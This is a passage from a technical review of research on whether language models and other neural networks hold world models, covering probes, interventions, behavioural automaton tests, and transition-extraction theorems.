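A 2025 study by Park and colleagues suggested that models can form such representations without further training. The researchers assigned an unrelated word to each position on a grid, then gave the models the list of words visited on a long random walk. As the walk went on, the models' representations of neighbouring words moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid. This map might not count as learned by the 2025 definition, since the walk puts neighbouring words side by side and counting which words appear together would reveal much of the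 layout. The map's presence also doesn't establish that a model can use it.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sizes of Gemma 3 and on OLMo 2. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid next word when it formed the start of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The maps in their activations were about equally good in both cases.

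A harder task required the models to apply the map. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a hidden rule, such as "move two cells down", and then a new word whose pair the model had to complete. On a 4×4 grid, accuracy was about 40%. When the prompt also listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could often infer the rule from the layout. Lepori and colleagues call the representations "largely inert", meaning that a probe can decode them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

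GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two Gemini models scored nearly perfectly when the prompt spelled out the layout.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that accuracy rose in nine models from seven families when they were given up to 32 worked examples from different worlds. GPT-6.1-Terra, which had to answer without written reasoning, exceeded 80% accuracy. Each example contained a complete problem with its own walk, word pairs and answer, and placed the words differently on the grid. Lepori and colleagues had tried three examples that all used the same placement, without success.

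The worked examples in the prompt didn't seem to improve the map, since probes recovered the grid equally well with or without them. But with the examples, the model encoded the map along different directions in the activations, and its predictions depended on the map more. The researchers erased the map from the activations of three Qwen3 models and compared the harm to the correct answer with the harm from erasing an unrelated part of the same size. Erasing the map did more harm than erasing the unrelated part, and the difference was larger when the prompt included the examples.

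Elimination can explain part of the improvement. On the 4×4 grid, the six word pairs and the query use up 13 of the 16 words, so a model that learns never to repeat a word has three candidates left and will guess right a third of the time. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the query's walk, which destroys the information about the layout. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their gain probably came from elimination. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other closed models did clearly worse, so they must have been using the layout. The same arithmetic applies to the two-step task of Lepori and colleagues, where 40% accuracy is not much better than elimination alone would give.

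Other experiments found that models do use representations formed from a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters. Each sequence came from a process that produces letters as it moves between a few hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given the letters so far. For 40 processes, all chosen because the models could predict them well, linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

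One family of processes fails the "emergent" condition because the belief state is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. In two other families, the activations contained more information about the belief state than those probabilities could explain. When Balcells and colleagues edited the activations at the last ten positions to encode a different belief state, the predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. They caution that the shift might come only from the part of the belief state that determines the next letter.

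These results are compatible with those of Lepori and colleagues. The models in the letter experiment used the belief state to continue the sequence that had produced it. Gemma and OLMo could also continue a walk directly, but they failed when they had to use the map for a different task.

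## Whether one definition can test both

Researchers in the two fields have published definitions that exclude each other's main examples. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation P̂ of the environment's transition function P with bounded error, |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε. It excludes "representations of the environment state alone" and cites the Othello-GPT paper by Li and colleagues as an example. Li and colleagues require only a representation of the state, and by their definition Ha and Schmidhuber's networks need not contain a world model.

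Neither property guarantees the other. The odd-even model of the five cells is a learned dynamics model that can run forward indefinitely, but it doesn't represent the cell, so no probe can recover the cell from it. If the states are the five cells, the model also fails Richens and colleagues' definition, because it can't give P(4 | 3, R). Their definition is therefore stricter than reinforcement-learning practice, where MuZero's model counts as a world model whether or not it matches the real transitions.

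In the opposite case, a network rereads the whole walk after every letter and finds the cell by counting the Rs and Ls. A probe finds the correct cell every time, but the network never computes the next cell from the current one. If we overwrite its count with "cell 4" and then feed it an R, it counts the letters again and our edit has no effect. An observer can still find out what R does by adding an R to the walk and probing again, but the network has no component that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. More simply, a network given only photographs of the track could represent the cell perfectly and contain nothing about moves.

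### Testing behaviour

Researchers also disagree about whether to examine a network's internals or its behaviour. Li and colleagues want evidence from the internals, while *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests that use only the outputs. These tests apply to worlds that can be described by a *deterministic finite automaton*, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives one next state for each state and token. The five-cell world, Othello and a street map all qualify.

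The obvious behavioural test, whether the network's top prediction is a legal move, is weak. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random can make an illegal move only once a column has filled up. If the board has 1,000 rows, the program picks a legal move in more than 99% of states.

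Longer continuations can separate states that a single move can't. In the five-cell world, cells 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, but L L is legal only from cell 3 and R R R only from cell 2. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, guarantees that such a sequence exists for every pair of states, provided the automaton has no redundant ones. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on it:

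- *Compression*: two sequences that reach the same state, such as R and R R L, should allow the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: two sequences that reach different states should allow different continuations, and the differences should be the correct ones.

A token counts as allowed if the network gives it more than 1% probability. The compression test samples 30 continuations after one of two sequences and checks whether each is allowed after the other. The network fails the test if even one is not.

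They applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using start and end points from real taxi rides. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. Some networks saw shortest routes, some saw routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and others saw random walks. The results were as follows, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
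|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing sequences that actually distinguish the two states, and recall is the share of the true distinguishing sequences that the network gets right. In the random-walk network, a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, but for half of the states, the network allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place. The network scored 100% when the researchers compared only single turns, so the mismatches appeared only in longer continuations.

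The shortest-route networks' poor recall probably comes partly from their training data. A network that reproduced that data perfectly would give legal but roundabout turns almost no probability, which would lower its recall. But these networks also produced illegal routes. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of a network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes. Replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced.

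The two Othello-GPT networks differed in the same way. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games stayed legal, but 5% of the championship-game network's did. The behavioural tests therefore agree with the probes and interventions for the random-game network.

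Li and colleagues' lookup-table objection applies to both tests, since a table of every legal ten-move walk would pass them on walks of that length. The objection is weaker for large worlds. No table could hold every route of up to 100 turns through Manhattan, so a network that passed the tests on unseen routes would have to treat many of them as equivalent. Passing still wouldn't show how it did so. The random-walk network, however, shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee coherent behaviour.

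### Reading transition probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues also work from behaviour alone, and prove that the transition function can be recovered from a sufficiently capable agent's choices. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach cell 3, then play R", or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is sufficiently capable if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

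Suppose we want to know P(4 | 3, R) on the slippery floor, where the true value is 0.9. We ask the agent to go to cell 3, play R and return, ten times. The agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that at most r attempts reach cell 4 or that more than r do, and its first action shows which it chose. It achieves its goal if that outcome occurs.

With r = 8, the option "more than 8" has a probability of 0.74, so a perfect agent chooses it. With r = 9, the option "more than 9" requires ten successes out of ten, which has a probability of 0.35, so the agent switches to "at most 9". We can infer from this switch that about nine attempts in ten succeed, without examining the agent's internals or trying R ourselves.

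The theorem guarantees that an estimate obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with δ = 0.75 may achieve only a quarter of the best possible success rate, but the bound is again 0.1 if it achieves this up to depth 201. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability.

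Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for these agents. The extracted models still had low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The theorem covers only agents that observe the full state, so it doesn't apply to a walker with only a wall sensor. It also requires the agent to be competent at many different goals. An agent that planned with the odd-even model couldn't reliably go to cell 5 on request, so the theorem is consistent with value-equivalent models that discard most of the state. For short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract the transition probabilities from the policy. They do this by constructing such an agent that is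 optimal whatever those probabilities are.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table of goals, histories and actions could meet its conditions, so the lookup-table objection applies here too.

Richens and colleagues object that assuming an agent behaves competently after an intervention is nearly the same as assuming it has a causal world model, so the argument "risks circular reasoning". This objection is fair against a definition that assumes the right response, but weaker against the Othello-GPT experiments, which measured the response and could have found that the edits did nothing. Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that their own method can underestimate an agent that has learned the dynamics but plans badly. A probe might still detect what such an agent has learned.

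Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, relax the demand for broad competence. They prove that an imperfect agent that considers only its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level on goals of unlimited depth. They therefore require competence only on goals whose best success probability depends on a single transition. For δ below 0.5, their bound on the error is

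1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With n = 51 and δ = 0, this is about 0.01, compared with 0.1 for P = 0.5 under the earlier theorem. The disadvantage is that the procedure for checking an agent's competence needs the true probability of the transition, or a good estimate of it, so it can certify which parts of a known world an agent has learned but can't map an unknown world. In a maze with 625 states, an agent found near-optimal routes to a key and a door that the researchers had placed at certified transitions. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones, the agent often got stuck in loops.

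### A joint test

Li and colleagues call for an extension of their definition to states, actions and the results of actions. One way to test for all three is to combine a probe with the transition function. Let z be a system's internal activity, g a probe that reads the state from it, and T the rule that gives the next state in a deterministic world. (In a world with chance, the test would compare probabilities.) The system would have to meet two conditions:

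- *Update*: if action a changes the activity from z to z′, then g(z′) = T(g(z), a). Decoding the state after the action gives the same answer as applying the action to the decoded state.
- *Edit*: if we change z so that it encodes another state, the system's predictions over the next several steps should follow from that state.

The odd-even model fails the update condition because no probe can read the cell from it. The counting network meets that condition, since its count is always right, but fails the edit condition because it goes back to the letters. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) likewise measures decoding, transitions and interventions separately, because "success on one leaves the others unresolved". The test is the same whether designers built the model or training produced it as a by-product.

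In *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*, Yang (2026) tested a stricter version of the update condition in the language model Qwen3-4B. The prompts described containers that were empty or held one of four colours, and actions that emptied or filled them. For each action, Yang fitted an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) from the model's activity before the action to its activity after, then tested the map on containers left out of the fitting. An error of 0 means the map's prediction is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than assuming the activity doesn't change.

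At layer 28 of 36, a probe decoded the container's state with 83% accuracy, and edits to the activity changed the model's output. The maps had an average error of 0.52 for one action. Chaining two maps raised the error to 0.81, worse than the 0.69 from applying only the second. A single map fitted to both actions together reached 0.44, so a map of the same kind could capture something the one-step maps missed. The one-step maps did better at layers 4 and 16, but edits there had no detectable effect on the output. The same procedure passed on an artificial system in which every action was an affine map, so the test can succeed. But Yang looked only at the final token, and a transformer can attend to earlier tokens directly, so the model might update its state in a way that these maps don't cover.

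Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tested the edit condition for a single step. They trained transformers of the same size on Othello and on simpler variants, edited the board in the activations, and scored the next prediction from −1 (matching the unedited board) to +1 (matching the edited one). In standard Othello, edits along a linear probe's directions scored +0.82. In a variant where discs never flip, a linear probe decoded the board perfectly, but the edits scored −0.95. A disc's colour there depends only on its square, so the network never needs to represent colour separately.

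Their second environment was a flat world with two moving discs, which the network received as one-dimensional images. Edits along a linear probe's directions failed there, with a score of −0.10. Edits using a function trained in the opposite direction, from the true state to the network's activity, succeeded with a score of +0.59. The researchers then rendered each frame from a new viewpoint that the network couldn't predict, so it had to prepare for many possible views. In a low-resolution version of this world, the score for probe-based edits rose from +0.21 to +0.55. This resembles the result of Richens and colleagues, because in both cases a system that has to handle more possibilities must retain more information about its world.

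*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) comes closest to the full edit condition. Liu and Chen trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of two colliding objects, edited its 192-number hidden state once to change one object's velocity, and ran the network for 12 steps without new observations. To pass, a network had to produce the intended rollout in at least 80% of cases, both with and without collisions. Two of three newly trained networks passed. The third reached 97% in cases with collisions but 71% in those without. Random edits of the same size failed on all three.

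The results for edits to an object's position were less convincing. The rollouts met the numerical criteria after the intended edits, but also after random edits and after no edit at all, so meeting the criteria didn't show that the intended edit had worked. The velocity results also come from favourable conditions, because Liu and Chen had trained the networks on examples of changed velocities and derived the edits from the hidden states those examples produced. The networks were also learned dynamics models by design, so the results don't show whether a language model could pass.

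### Choices to make before testing

A joint test must start with a list of world variables. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that every language model fits the formal definition of a world model if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. This transition is always correct, but it contains nothing about the world that the text describes. Similarly, the odd-even model meets the update condition if the only variable is whether the cell number is odd or even.

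Researchers also have to choose a class of probes and a method for turning a probe into an edit. In the flat world with two discs, different editing methods lead to opposite conclusions. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, favour features that don't respond faithfully to interventions.

A system might make accurate predictions for the moves its usual policy makes but not for others, as MuZero does, or produce good routes until someone forces a detour. Anyone who claims that a system has a world model should therefore specify which actions, goals and number of steps the claim covers.

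Finally, the test needs a limit on how much error is allowed. Yang set the error limit for the one-step maps at 0.50 in advance, and 4 of the 15 combinations of action and dataset at layer 28 met it. None would have passed with a limit of 0.40, and all 15 would have passed with a limit of 0.58.
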